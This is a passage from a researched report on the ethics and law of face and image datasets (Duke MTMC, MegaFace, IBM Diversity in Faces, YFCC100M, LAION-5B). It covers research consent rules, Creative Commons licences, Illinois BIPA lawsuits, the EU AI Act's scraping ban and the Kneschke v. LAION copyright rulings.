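Without an exemption, the lab needs informed consent, normally on a signed form. The form must open with the key reasons for and against taking part. It must also cover the points the *Belmont Report* already called for, state how long participation will last and how far the records will stay confidential, and name someone to contact. It must not make participants waive, or appear to waive, any legal right. This rule is awkward for a curator who wants volunteers to submit selfies under CC BY 4.0, because the licence includes a limited waiver of privacy and publicity rights.

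For identifiable private information, the form must also tell people either that researchers might remove the identifiers and then reuse or share the data without asking again, or that nobody will reuse it. This choice works better for a spreadsheet than for video, where the face is the identifier and removing it may ruin the data.

### Broad consent and waivers

Since the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, researchers have been able to ask for broad consent, which covers storing identifiable information and using it in later research. Before that, if the original consent form did not adequately describe a new study, they had to find the participants again, remove the identifiers or persuade the review board to waive consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

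Someone giving broad consent learns what types of research may follow, what data researchers may use and perhaps share, which kinds of institution may use it, and for how long, which can be indefinitely. Unless the researchers plan to give participants details of each study, they must warn them that they will not hear about individual studies and might have refused some of them. This arrangement is more candid than most dataset licences. But a later study qualifies for the exemption tied to broad consent only if a board confirms that the study falls within that consent. A repository that vets requests can arrange this review, but a lab that offers an open download cannot do so for most users because it has no contact with them.

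If someone refuses broad consent, the board may not later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable information. Only researchers who ask for broad consent therefore have to keep track of refusals.

For the courtyard, the lab would probably request a waiver, since it cannot collect signatures from 2,000 passers-by. The board may grant one if all of the following hold:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations.
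- The lab could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
- If the lab needs identifiable information, it could not practicably use the information in another form.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the lab will give people further information afterwards.

The lab could argue that cameras are already part of daily life. It would have a weaker case that getting consent was impracticable, because it could have paid a few hundred volunteers to walk about. It could reply, as Boult did, that volunteers behave differently. That is plausible for a study of faces caught off guard, but less plausible for one about following people between cameras.

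Before approving the study, the board also weighs the risks to the subjects against the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. It can consider the risk that someone will use the video to find a particular student. It should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which seems to rule out the worry that better tracking will help a government follow its critics. A cautious board might then ask for an enclosed area, clear notices and access on request, roughly what Duke's board had approved. If the lab later wants to move outdoors or publish the video, it has to tell the board and wait for approval. Tomasi missed this step.

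### Why scraped pictures usually escape review

If the lab downloads a million photographs from public web pages instead of filming people, most of its obligations under the Common Rule no longer apply. It has no contact with the people shown, and a review board probably wouldn't consider pictures that anyone can view private. Even if some do count as identifiable private information, the rule exempts secondary research on such information when it is publicly available.

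Karl Ricanek, a researcher at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, and his team built a face dataset from dozens of YouTube videos in which transgender people had documented their transitions. They chose these videos because the changes in people's faces were a hard test for recognition software. According to Vice's *Facial recognition researcher left a trans database exposed for years*, the university's ethics board told Ricanek that he did not need its approval. People who post such videos have an unusually strong interest in not being recognised by strangers, but the exemption for public information applies regardless. A board likewise ruled that Hong and colleagues' audit of scraped data was not human-subjects research.

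The rule has a reasonable defence. Other people may look at a public picture without asking a committee, so it would be odd to make federally funded researchers ask. Without the rule, historians, linguists and social scientists would have to seek approval for a lot of harmless reading. Albert Gidari, then consulting director of privacy at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, also made a constitutional argument to The Stanford Daily. He said that sharing a photograph of what one has seen in public is a form of speech, and that a face template is only a mathematical representation of the picture.

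The main official criticism comes from a committee that advises HHS, the US health department, on research with human subjects. In July 2022 it concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people concerned. The exemptions date from before researchers commonly used AI and very large datasets. The committee also doubted that "public" still means what it did, now that people have to share once-private information online to take part in ordinary life. Researchers can also combine datasets to infer things that people never disclosed.

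The defence is persuasive when someone reads or quotes a few public posts. It is much weaker when a lab gathers millions of pictures, labels the faces and gives the result to anyone, because the people shown then lose their practical obscurity. Gidari's argument is also about what the law may forbid, and a university can ask more of its researchers than the law does.

However, removing the exemption alone might change little. The HHS committee expected boards to treat most AI research on existing data as minimal risk and very likely waive consent, because contacting so many people would be impracticable. It also noted that boards are allowed to consider benefits to society but not long-range harms, and that the most important harms of AI research fall on groups. A useful reform would therefore have to change what boards are allowed to consider, as well as which projects they review.

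The exemption also meant that many researchers elsewhere probably did not have to consult their own review boards before using Duke MTMC. Once the video was on an open website, they could treat it as publicly available, even though Duke's board had never approved the release.

### Recent guidance in the United States and Europe

The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year of the rule's revision and at least every four years thereafter. They must also assess which technologies can make apparently anonymous data identifiable. In 2022 the HHS committee urged the health secretary to carry out the required re-examination and to consider whether identifiability is still a useful limit. The federal Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on the practical difficulties of applying the Common Rule to AI (OHRP, 2024).

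In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the main question as one for policymakers: whether the rule sufficiently protects people when researchers reuse identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether it should apply to such work. The text of the regulation therefore matters more to a curator than these discussions.

In Europe, the third version of the *Living Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Research* appeared in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (techinhsr, 2026) predicts that they will influence universities and funders. European researchers must also follow data protection law, which can apply to public photographs whether or not an ethics board reviews the project.

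### Consent forms in the laboratory, faces in a gallery

Researchers were collecting images of faces with consent long before these disputes. Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, describes two datasets of facial expressions, JAFFE and Cohn-Kanade, and a face recognition dataset, FERET. For JAFFE, he and two colleagues photographed Japanese women posing expressions in 1996. Ethics committees oversaw all three projects, and the people shown gave informed consent. The same is true of FHIBE, a much newer collection of photographs. The terms of the three older datasets allow non-commercial scientific research and limited reproduction in scholarly articles, but forbid redistribution. People who wanted FERET or Cohn-Kanade had to sign an application, while JAFFE's curators relied on an honour code.

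From September 2019 the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen showed pictures from all three in "Training Humans", an exhibition in Milan that criticised how computer-vision researchers collect and label people. A related show, "Making Faces", followed in Paris. Visitors and professional photographers took pictures of the displays, which spread through social media and the press. One picture, which clearly showed a JAFFE volunteer's face, went on sale at Getty Images. Lyons told the volunteer, who by then had a public career, and she was shocked. He got that picture removed after several days of emails and international calls, but never managed to trace and remove the rest.

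The artists and their host, the Fondazione Prada, maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. Lyons calls this untenable, since visitors bought tickets and the catalogue was for sale. Crawford said that people who recognised themselves could ask to have their faces removed. Lyons replies that informed consent has to come beforehand, and he is surely right, because by the time someone asks, other visitors may have photographed the picture.

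Lyons is a party to the dispute he describes. He and his colleagues made the JAFFE pictures to study how people perceive expressions, and later shared them with other scientists, many of whom used them to train and compare classification software. The terms allow that use, but the volunteers who posed in 1996 may not have expected it any more than they expected a gallery exhibition. The consent form and the terms did record what the curators had promised, so Lyons could show that the exhibition broke that promise, whereas the customers in the Brainwash café had no comparable record.

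### What withdrawal achieved

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined what happens to a dataset after its curators take it down. They read 946 papers that cited Duke MTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, the face recognition benchmark Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from these. They also searched for remaining copies of Duke MTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, the two datasets that had been withdrawn.

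| What remained | Duke MTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original | None found | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org |
| Derived datasets containing original images | 2 | 5 |
| Code repositories with models trained on the data | None found | 20 |
| Papers from 2020 using the data, in a sample of about 20% | 73 | 54 |

If the sample is representative, about 365 papers published in 2020 used Duke MTMC or a derivative. Researchers may have begun some of that work before the withdrawal, but the count leaves out unpublished and commercial use. The withdrawal removed the full video from the places where Peng and colleagues looked. It had less effect on research because many researchers were using the cropped images of pedestrians in Duke MTMC-ReID, which other people hosted.

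The curators also did not make clear that others should stop using the data. The Duke web page returned an error. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, where a computer scientist in another country was unlikely to see it. Microsoft removed the MS-Celeb-1M site in April 2019 and explained in June, when a reporter asked, that the research challenge was over. Someone who downloaded a derivative dataset in 2020 might not have known that anything was wrong.

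The official copies of the licences disappeared along with the websites. The Duke licence prohibited commercial use, and all four derivative datasets that Peng and colleagues checked repeated that condition, but it did not prohibit use by governments or armies. For MS-Celeb-1M, they found 21 repositories with trained models, only three of which kept the restriction to non-commercial use.

Crawford and Paglen have objected to deleting datasets because outsiders need to be able to study those used to train systems in everyday use. Curators could address this objection by keeping one copy under strict access rules and telling everyone else to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues recommend an explicit retraction notice, visible wherever derived datasets remain available.

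Peng and colleagues also want conferences to do more, because much machine-learning research never comes before an ethics board. Under their proposal, authors would have to name each dataset they use, justify the choice, confirm they have followed its terms and check whether its curators have retracted it. By 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had ethics guidelines on using datasets and a separate track for papers about datasets. Conference reviewers can hold company researchers and users of scraped data to the same standard as everyone else. But reviewers usually see a paper only after the curators have collected the data, so Peng and colleagues tentatively suggest that conferences also review proposals for new datasets before collection starts.

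## MegaFace and Diversity in Faces: Creative Commons photos used for face recognition

Researchers who wanted millions of faces turned to Flickr, where photographers had posted them, often under a Creative Commons licence. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released YFCC100M, a list of 100 million Flickr photographs and videos under such licences. Two groups used photographs from the list without asking the people in them for consent. Researchers at the University of Washington used them for MegaFace, a test of face recognition software, and IBM used them for Diversity in Faces, a set of facial measurements meant to help reduce bias.

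### YFCC100M: a list of 100 million items

The creators of YFCC100M tried to be more careful than their peers. In *YFCC100M* (2015), Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues complained that researchers collected pictures under a general claim of academic fair use and ignored the licences. David Shamma, one of the creators, recalled the prevailing attitude as "No harm, no foul" in *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*, a 2019 CNN story published by CBS News. The team included only items that uploaders had released under a Creative Commons licence: 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos. According to *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), 578,268 Flickr users had posted the photographs.

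The download was a text file in which each entry linked to one item and gave its uploader, title, tags, date, licence and, where available, location. The creators favoured items with a location, so nearly half of the photographs had one. Anyone who opened the file could therefore often see where a family picture had been taken.

Thomee and colleagues called the collection "free and legal to use". That was true only for people who followed the licences. All the licences require credit, about 68% of the items could not be used commercially, and about 31% of the photographs could not be shared in altered form. The paper explained the licence types and offered rules for complying with them, but the phrase spread more widely than the rules. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, found that a computing journal had changed it to "free and legal for all". The curators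 of FairFace, a later face dataset, wrote that pictures from the collection "can be freely shared for a research purpose".

Harvey counts Snapchat and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm tied to the CIA, among the institutions behind YFCC100M. So does *AI_Commons* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023), a report from the think tank Open Future. The YFCC100M paper lists both firms as employers of two of its authors, but according to its notes, those two did the work at Yahoo Labs and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Livermore also works on national security, so Harvey is right that there was a defence interest, but the evidence for the CIA's involvement is weak.

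YFCC100M was not a face dataset, but its creators listed face recognition among the problems it could help with and planned to add outlines of faces later. Their software found people in about 11.3 million of the photographs. Shamma told CNN that people expect others to reuse their pictures until they learn the exact purpose. Someone who chose a Creative Commons licence in 2006 knew that strangers might copy the picture but had no particular reason to think of face recognition.

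### MegaFace: a crowd of strangers

By 2015 the best face recognition programs scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which contains 13,000 photographs of about 5,000 people, mostly celebrities. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) tested how well programs worked with many more faces. In its main test, a program receives a photograph of a known person and has to find another photograph of the same person among up to a million "distractors", the faces of other people. Programs that had scored above 95% on the old test ranked the right face first only 35–75% of the time. This result was as useful to critics of face recognition as to companies selling it.

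The MegaFace team needed a million faces for its crowd of distractors, and there were not enough celebrities to supply them. Large companies had bigger collections, but according to the paper, these were subject to privacy constraints and not public. The team wanted a public dataset "free of licensing restrictions" and thought YFCC100M met this requirement.

The researchers went through about 500,000 Flickr accounts, taking the first photograph with a large enough face from each, then the second, and so on. If a photograph showed several people, they took every face that was large enough. This gave them about a million faces, which they estimated belonged to more than 690,000 people. They cropped each picture around the head, marked 49 points on the face and estimated the angle of the head, which they could do without knowing who anyone was.

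*Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) introduced a second version of the dataset, a training set with 672,000 identities, each grouping pictures that should all show the same person. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) counts 4,753,320 faces in it, from 3,311,471 photographs posted by 48,383 Flickr users, with 68 points marked on each face. Most people in the first version appeared only once, but developers could use the second to train software to recognise the same person in different pictures, though not by name.

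Samsung, Google, Intel and the US National Science Foundation helped pay for MegaFace, according to Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns*. People who wanted the data had to request it from the university. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, obtained the list of requests under a public records law. The list has thousands of entries, including Google, Facebook, Huawei, Hikvision, SenseTime, Europol and the Turkish police. The chief executive of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces, also requested the data. The list suggests that the university refused few applicants, if any, and that the request procedure therefore did little to protect the people in the photos.

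Other researchers built new datasets from MegaFace. They made TinyFace to study recognition in low-resolution pictures such as CCTV footage, and DiveFace to sort faces by gender and three broad ethnic groups. Parents who had posted photos of a birthday party could not have kept track of these later uses.

Hill and Aaron Krolik published their article in October 2019. As excerpted by KIM, a research group in Karlsruhe, it opens with childhood pictures of Chloe and Jasper Papa with their parents. Harvey reports that the university stopped distributing MegaFace within days but did not announce this until about June 2020. The official reason was that the challenge had ended.

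### Diversity in Faces: IBM's measurements

IBM had a better reason than most for collecting faces. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) compared eight existing face datasets and found that in six of them more than 80% of the people had lighter skin. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, 77% of the people were men. Earlier research had shown that software was worse at estimating gender for dark-skinned women than for white men. A company that sells face analysis ought to investigate such errors, and IBM intended to share its data so that others could investigate them too.

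Merler and colleagues started from the links in YFCC100M. They downloaded only photographs that were still online and had a CC licence, which excluded any that uploaders had since deleted. They then found the faces, marked 68 points on each and discarded those that were too small or turned away from the camera, leaving about 970,000.

The team used the 68 points to locate 19 anatomical landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, and to calculate 28 measurements of the head and face. They added measures of symmetry, contrast and skin colour. Software estimated each person's age and gender, and three paid workers also judged both from the picture. The researchers illustrated the landmarks in their paper with a computer-generated face that belonged to no known person.

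The dataset was less of a remedy for bias than some of the coverage suggested. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that it was not fully balanced, because Flickr users are not a representative group. They offered a way to measure how varied a collection of faces is. Measuring variety may require many faces, but testing for bias does not always. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, for example, which other researchers had built to test gender estimation, contained 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. Another objection, familiar from the Uyghur study, is that people under surveillance may not benefit from software that recognises them more accurately.

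| Step | Who decided | What they added | What the uploader probably knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting on Flickr | The uploader | A CC licence, tags, sometimes a location | That strangers could reuse the picture |
| YFCC100M, 2014 | Yahoo and its research partners | A place in a searchable list | Nothing, unless they followed such research |
| MegaFace, 2015 and 2017 | University of Washington researchers | Face boxes, facial points, later identity groups | Nothing until press reports in 2019 |
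| Diversity in Faces, 2019 | IBM researchers | Facial measurements, skin colour, estimates of age and gender | Nothing until press reports in March 2019 |

The people in the photos knew less than the uploaders at every step. Some had posed for a friend without being told that the picture would go on Flickr, and others, such as toddlers, could not have understood this. Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* (2021) finds that "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" are among the ten most common tags in a sample of Diversity in Faces.

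### IBM's defence and its opt-out

On 12 March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had used the pictures without the consent of the people in them. Its headline called the photographs "scraped" and included the words "without consent". Harlow (2019), in a lawyer's blog post titled *IBM's Facial Recognition Database*, objected that the photographs were licensed. That is a fair correction about the photographers' copyright, but a licence from a photographer does not establish that the people in the pictures consented.

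IBM said that it gave access only to "verified researchers" and that individuals could opt out, according to *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019). It also said that it was using the pictures for research and not commercially, according to *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (Axios, 2019). These were real safeguards compared with an open download, but the verified researchers included people at other companies, as the later lawsuits against Microsoft and Amazon confirmed.

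The opt-out was hard to use. Photographers had to email IBM links to their pictures, but IBM didn't publish a list of affected users or offer a way to search the dataset. NBC built a search tool. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, entered her Flickr username and found about a dozen of her pictures, including a self-portrait and a snapshot of a friend's family eating ice cream. She then had to email IBM and authorise it to use her Flickr ID to find each photograph. She told CNN that she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all".

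West at least knew her own username. IBM also accepted opt-out requests from the people shown in the photos, including her friend's two young daughters, but to find the picture, they or their parents would have had to know who had posted it and under what name. Robitzki's *Finders Keepers*, citing the NBC story, reports that another photographer had more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset and that IBM deleted four of them. IBM could also do little about copies that other researchers had already downloaded. It withdrew the dataset later in 2019.

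### Breaches of the licence

Some of the problems concerned copyright, and the photographers could have complained about them. Harvey looked up the licence of every photograph in the second version of MegaFace and found that 69% (2,284,369) barred commercial use. The proportion in YFCC100M is almost the same, as one would expect if the researchers had ignored the type of licence. Yet companies that sell face recognition asked for the data and used it to compare their products.

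It is less clear whether they broke the licences. The non-commercial condition rules out uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage". A university that publishes a free benchmark can argue that it is doing research, even with corporate funding. A vendor that tests a product on the same pictures and advertises the score has a much weaker argument. Harvey treats the list of requests as evidence of commercial use, but the list does not record what each company did with the data. Harvey also concedes that the legal position is unsettled.

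The missing credits are easier to establish. Every photograph in MegaFace required attribution, but the curators provided only a direct link to each image file, from which an ordinary reader could not identify the photographer. Harvey wrote in 2021 that IBM gave no credit in Diversity in Faces, but the 2022 study, based on part of the metadata, lists the question as unresolved.

Harvey counts 3,311,471 violations in MegaFace, one for each photograph. The count is right only if the curators needed the licence. Some experts told Tarkowski and Warso that compliance was irrelevant because fair use, or a European exception for text and data mining, might cover the work. Tarkowski and Warso write that the case did not seem to involve any breach of the licences, but then cite Harvey's findings of several breaches. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless the first refers only to the use of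 the pictures for face recognition, which the licences do not forbid.

### Harms outside the licence

If the University of Washington had left out every picture licensed only for non-commercial use and credited every photographer, about a million photographs would have remained, with their face boxes and facial points. The people in them would still have had no say, and police forces and surveillance companies could still have asked for the data.

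In some cases, full compliance with the licences would have done more harm to privacy, because the credit on a self-portrait can attach a real name to the facial measurements. MegaFace's curators broke the licences by leaving out the credits, but this also made the people in the pictures slightly harder to identify. Harvey's argument that a face dataset with proper credits would violate the GDPR is too broad as a general rule, since the GDPR's definition of biometric data depends on whether the processing allows unique identification. Curators do, however, face a conflict between crediting photographers and protecting the people pictured.

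Deleting a photograph from Flickr or making it private did not remove it from MegaFace, because the dataset's download included the image files themselves, 855 gigabytes in total.

### Creative Commons' answer, and two responses to it

Creative Commons replied to the NBC story within a day. Its statement of 13 March 2019, *Use and Fair Use*, said that the organisation did not yet have all the facts about IBM's dataset. It argued that a different licence might not have stopped IBM, because fair use allows people to use all types of content freely. It also said that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", to settle questions of research ethics or to regulate surveillance, and that those problems "belong in the public policy space".

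Both points are legally sound, at least in the United States, although the first overstated how certain fair use is. They were little help to West, who was surprised and angry to find her pictures in the dataset. Creative Commons was more sympathetic by March 2021, when its *Should CC-Licensed Content be Used to Train AI?* acknowledged that worries about face recognition were leading some people not to share their work. It still supported broad access for training AI in the public interest.

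Harvey thinks the licences are part of the problem because they made the pictures easy to find and filter, and gave researchers a reason to believe they were entitled to use them. By Harvey's estimate, at most 2.3% of Flickr's pictures have a CC licence, yet the best-known Flickr face datasets come from that share. Harvey concludes that adding a CC licence to a picture probably makes a face in it more likely to end up in biometric research, and calls for a new licensing system that accounts for this risk.

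The history of face datasets supports only part of this argument. The pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild and MS-Celeb-1M came from news sites and search engines, without relying on open licences, so researchers would have collected faces anyway. But the licences did affect publication. The MegaFace team chose YFCC100M because its pictures could be "released for research". Without such licences, more of the large collections might have stayed inside companies, where fewer people could misuse them but outsiders could not examine them.

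A licence that forbids face recognition would also have limited effect. A developer could ignore it where fair use applies, and it could not undo the CC licences already granted for existing pictures. The decision would still belong to the photographer. West might choose such a licence for pictures of her friend's children, but another photographer might not.

Open Future commissioned Harvey's research and accepts much of it. Its summary, *Adam Harvey on CC licensing of AI training datasets* (2022), singles out the lack of legal expertise among the people who made and distributed the datasets. But Tarkowski and Warso put less of the blame on the licences than Harvey does. At one of their workshops someone asked who had dropped the ball, and the answer was "Everyone did." They describe a "governance vacuum" in which photographers, Flickr, Creative Commons, curators and users each left the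 problem to somebody else.

They propose treating copyright as a minimum and adding rules about access and responsible use, drawing on privacy law, research ethics and the norms of the communities that share the work. They also suggest tools that let people trace their pictures and opt out, though they admit that copies make any opt-out less effective. They point out that even a photographer who got a friend's permission has no standard way to record it for a curator to read later.

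This approach is more promising than a new licence because it can include the people pictured, but it is hard to enforce. Tarkowski and Warso do not say who could have refused Hikvision a copy of MegaFace, and CC licences bar curators from adding conditions to the pictures. Shared rules may work well for new datasets whose curators want to follow them. For other datasets, the people pictured need a law that gives them a claim of their own.

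### The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act

The United States has no general federal law on biometric data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company whose AI division had requested MegaFace, delete face recognition models developed with its users' pictures. But the case concerned Everalbum's deception of its own customers, and it gave no rights to strangers whose faces a company had found on Flickr.

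Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, protects "biometric identifiers", which include fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry". A private company must tell people in writing that it is collecting or storing such data, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release before collecting it. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, and it generally needs consent to pass it on.

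The act expressly excludes photographs, so a company does not collect a biometric identifier by copying the ice-cream picture, though it may do so if it measures the faces in it. Companies have argued that anything derived from a photograph should also be exempt. Several federal courts have rejected this argument because such an exemption would mean that the act hardly applied to modern face recognition.

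It is harder to decide which measurements count as face geometry. Face recognition software usually marks points on a face to align the picture, then computes a template to compare with others. The template is the clearest example. The 68 points alone are a less clear case, since they are mainly used for alignment. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a scan must at least be capable of identifying someone, so a company could argue that rough facial points fall outside the act. IBM's 28 measurements of the head and face are closer to what the act describes, although IBM collected them to study variety, not to identify anyone.

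People can sue without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are greater. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a new claim arises each time a company scans someone, which exposed companies to enormous damages. The legislature responded in August 2024 by allowing a person to recover only once when a company repeatedly collects their data by the same method or repeatedly discloses it to the same recipient. The amendment also made clear that an electronic signature is enough for a release.

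For a face dataset, the amendment means that a person who appears in 50 pictures probably has one claim for collection instead of 50. With a million faces, the total could still be large. Courts initially disagreed about whether the new limit applied to cases filed before the amendment.

### The lawsuits over Diversity in Faces

Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and the photographer Tim Janecyk, sued IBM in 2020 on behalf of everyone in the state whose face was in the dataset. Their complaint drew on IBM's own paper, which described 68 points on the face and the distances between facial features. That September, a federal judge in Chicago let the main claims go ahead, ruling that it was too early to decide IBM's argument that its conduct took place outside Illinois. The suit was still active when Harvey published the 2022 study.

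In July 2020 Vance and Janecyk also sued companies that had obtained the dataset from IBM, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the face recognition company FaceFirst. Illinois statutes do not normally apply outside the state, so the plaintiffs had to show that the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. On 17 October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Microsoft and Amazon because the plaintiffs had not shown this. A contractor in Washington state and an intern in New York had downloaded the dataset for Microsoft, and Amazon's downloads had also taken place outside Illinois. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures there, but the judge did not consider this enough.

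Facebook had less success with the same defence. In 2019 a federal appeals court thought the Illinois legislature had probably meant to protect people in the state even if a company processed their faces elsewhere. Facebook later settled the case for $650 million. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, which had received a file from IBM, Facebook had dealt directly with its users in Illinois.

If other courts follow the Seattle rulings, the act will be of little use against companies that download someone else's dataset. An Illinois resident might have a claim against the curator but none against companies whose engineers use the same measurements in other states. Alison Chang faced a related obstacle when the Texas court found that it lacked jurisdiction over Virgin Mobile Australia. The act also covers only private entities and excludes state and local government agencies. As a public university,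 the University of Washington could probably rely on that exclusion for MegaFace, though the companies that requested its data could not.

### The European ban on untargeted scraping

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for that purpose and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The ban has no exception for pictures under an open licence.

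The ban is clearly aimed at companies such as Clearview AI, which collected billions of pictures from the web so that its customers could identify a person by uploading a picture of their face. "Untargeted" means that the system gathers faces indiscriminately. The ban does not apply when the police search the web for pictures of one suspect, although other rules may.

The EU AI Act's ban on untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases probably would not have stopped MegaFace or Diversity in Faces. European Commission guidelines from February 2025, which do not bind the courts, say the ban does not cover databases used only to train or test models, provided that nobody identifies the people in them. MegaFace used a million photos of strangers as non-matching faces in a recognition test, and IBM measured the faces in its dataset without trying to identify anyone. The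 Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

The exclusion has some logic, since people can use a recognition database to find a particular stranger but ordinarily can't do so by training a model on numbered faces. But a curator cannot guarantee that others will use a dataset only for training. Anyone with a copy of MegaFace's pictures could compute templates from them and follow the image links back towards the accounts that posted them. That person would then have a recognition database, and the ban might apply if an AI system had scraped the faces indiscriminately. The original curator would not have broken any rule in Article 5, and whether collecting the faces was lawful would depend on data protection law.

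## LAION-5B: a copyright ruling and data protection law

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit association, published it in March 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The Yahoo team behind YFCC100M looked for pictures under an open licence. LAION instead relied on exceptions in copyright law, and two Hamburg courts have agreed that it could. Neither ruling deals with the people in the pictures, whose rights against LAION come mainly from the GDPR.

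### How LAION made the list

CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes how LAION built its dataset. LAION started from an American dataset that listed the web addresses and descriptions of images. It downloaded each image and used software to check whether the description matched. It dropped the pairs that matched poorly and kept the address, description and other metadata of the rest.

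The published LAION-5B list contains no pictures, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original websites. Website owners wrote many of the captions to describe pictures to people who cannot see them, and some captions include names.

### Kneschke v. LAION

In April 2023 the stock photographer Robert Kneschke found "heaps" of his pictures in a LAION dataset, according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024). He asked LAION to remove them, and LAION replied that it had no copies, only links to files that anyone could find online. Kneschke then sued because LAION had earlier downloaded the pictures, which it had to do to check their captions. LAION did not contest that this involved making a copy (TechnoLlama's *LAION wins copyright infringement lawsuit in German court*).

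The lawsuit concerns one photograph. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a preview of it from a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke asked the court to forbid the copying.

German copyright law contains both of the EU's exceptions for text and data mining. Section 44b is the general exception, which rightsholders can opt out of in machine-readable form. Section 60d covers research organisations with non-commercial aims and has no opt-out. The law defines mining as automated analysis to obtain information, especially about patterns, trends and correlations.

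The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under section 60d and left open whether section 44b also applied. On 10 December 2025 the city's higher regional court rejected his appeal and held that LAION could rely on both sections, according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025).

The appeal judges reasoned that checking whether a caption fits a picture is data mining under section 44b because it obtains information, so they did not need to decide whether training a generative model is also data mining. They treated the agency's ban on bots as Kneschke's own opt-out, but it was in ordinary language, and he had not shown that software could read such a sentence in 2021. A similar sentence might well count today, since language models can easily read ordinary prose.

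Under section 60d, the judges considered creating the dataset a form of applied research because it was a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. Companies could also use the dataset, but none had a decisive influence over LAION. If this part of the judgment stands, even a valid opt-out would not have helped Kneschke.

The judgment is not final. The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, and Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* reports the arguments. Kneschke's lawyer said that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one picture with one caption at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook case of data mining. LAION's argument seems stronger, because LAION repeated the comparison billions of times to build a single dataset.

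The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said the court must refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Six days later, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the court as "poised" to do so. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the court's decision.

The Luxembourg court already has a related case, in which a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November that the questions about training were inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He answered them anyway, saying that the mining exception usually covers AI training if developers have lawful access to the works and do not collect them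 from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

### What the copyright case leaves out

The result in Hamburg would have been the same if the disputed photograph had shown a model who had never heard of AI training, because neither exception depends on the consent of the person shown. Like Alison Chang, the model could not have opted out. If Kneschke ultimately wins, LAION may have to stop copying his photograph, but the model would benefit only if they wanted the same thing.

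Article 28 of the EU directive behind the two exceptions requires anyone who processes personal data under the directive to comply with the GDPR. LAION could therefore win every copyright case and still have to justify its use of personal data about the people in the pictures.

### Personal data and the controller

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The guidelines list pictures, along with names and contact details, as examples of data that directly identifies someone. The GDPR does not apply to the many entries in LAION-5B that show furniture or landscapes, but it does apply to the personal data mixed in with them.

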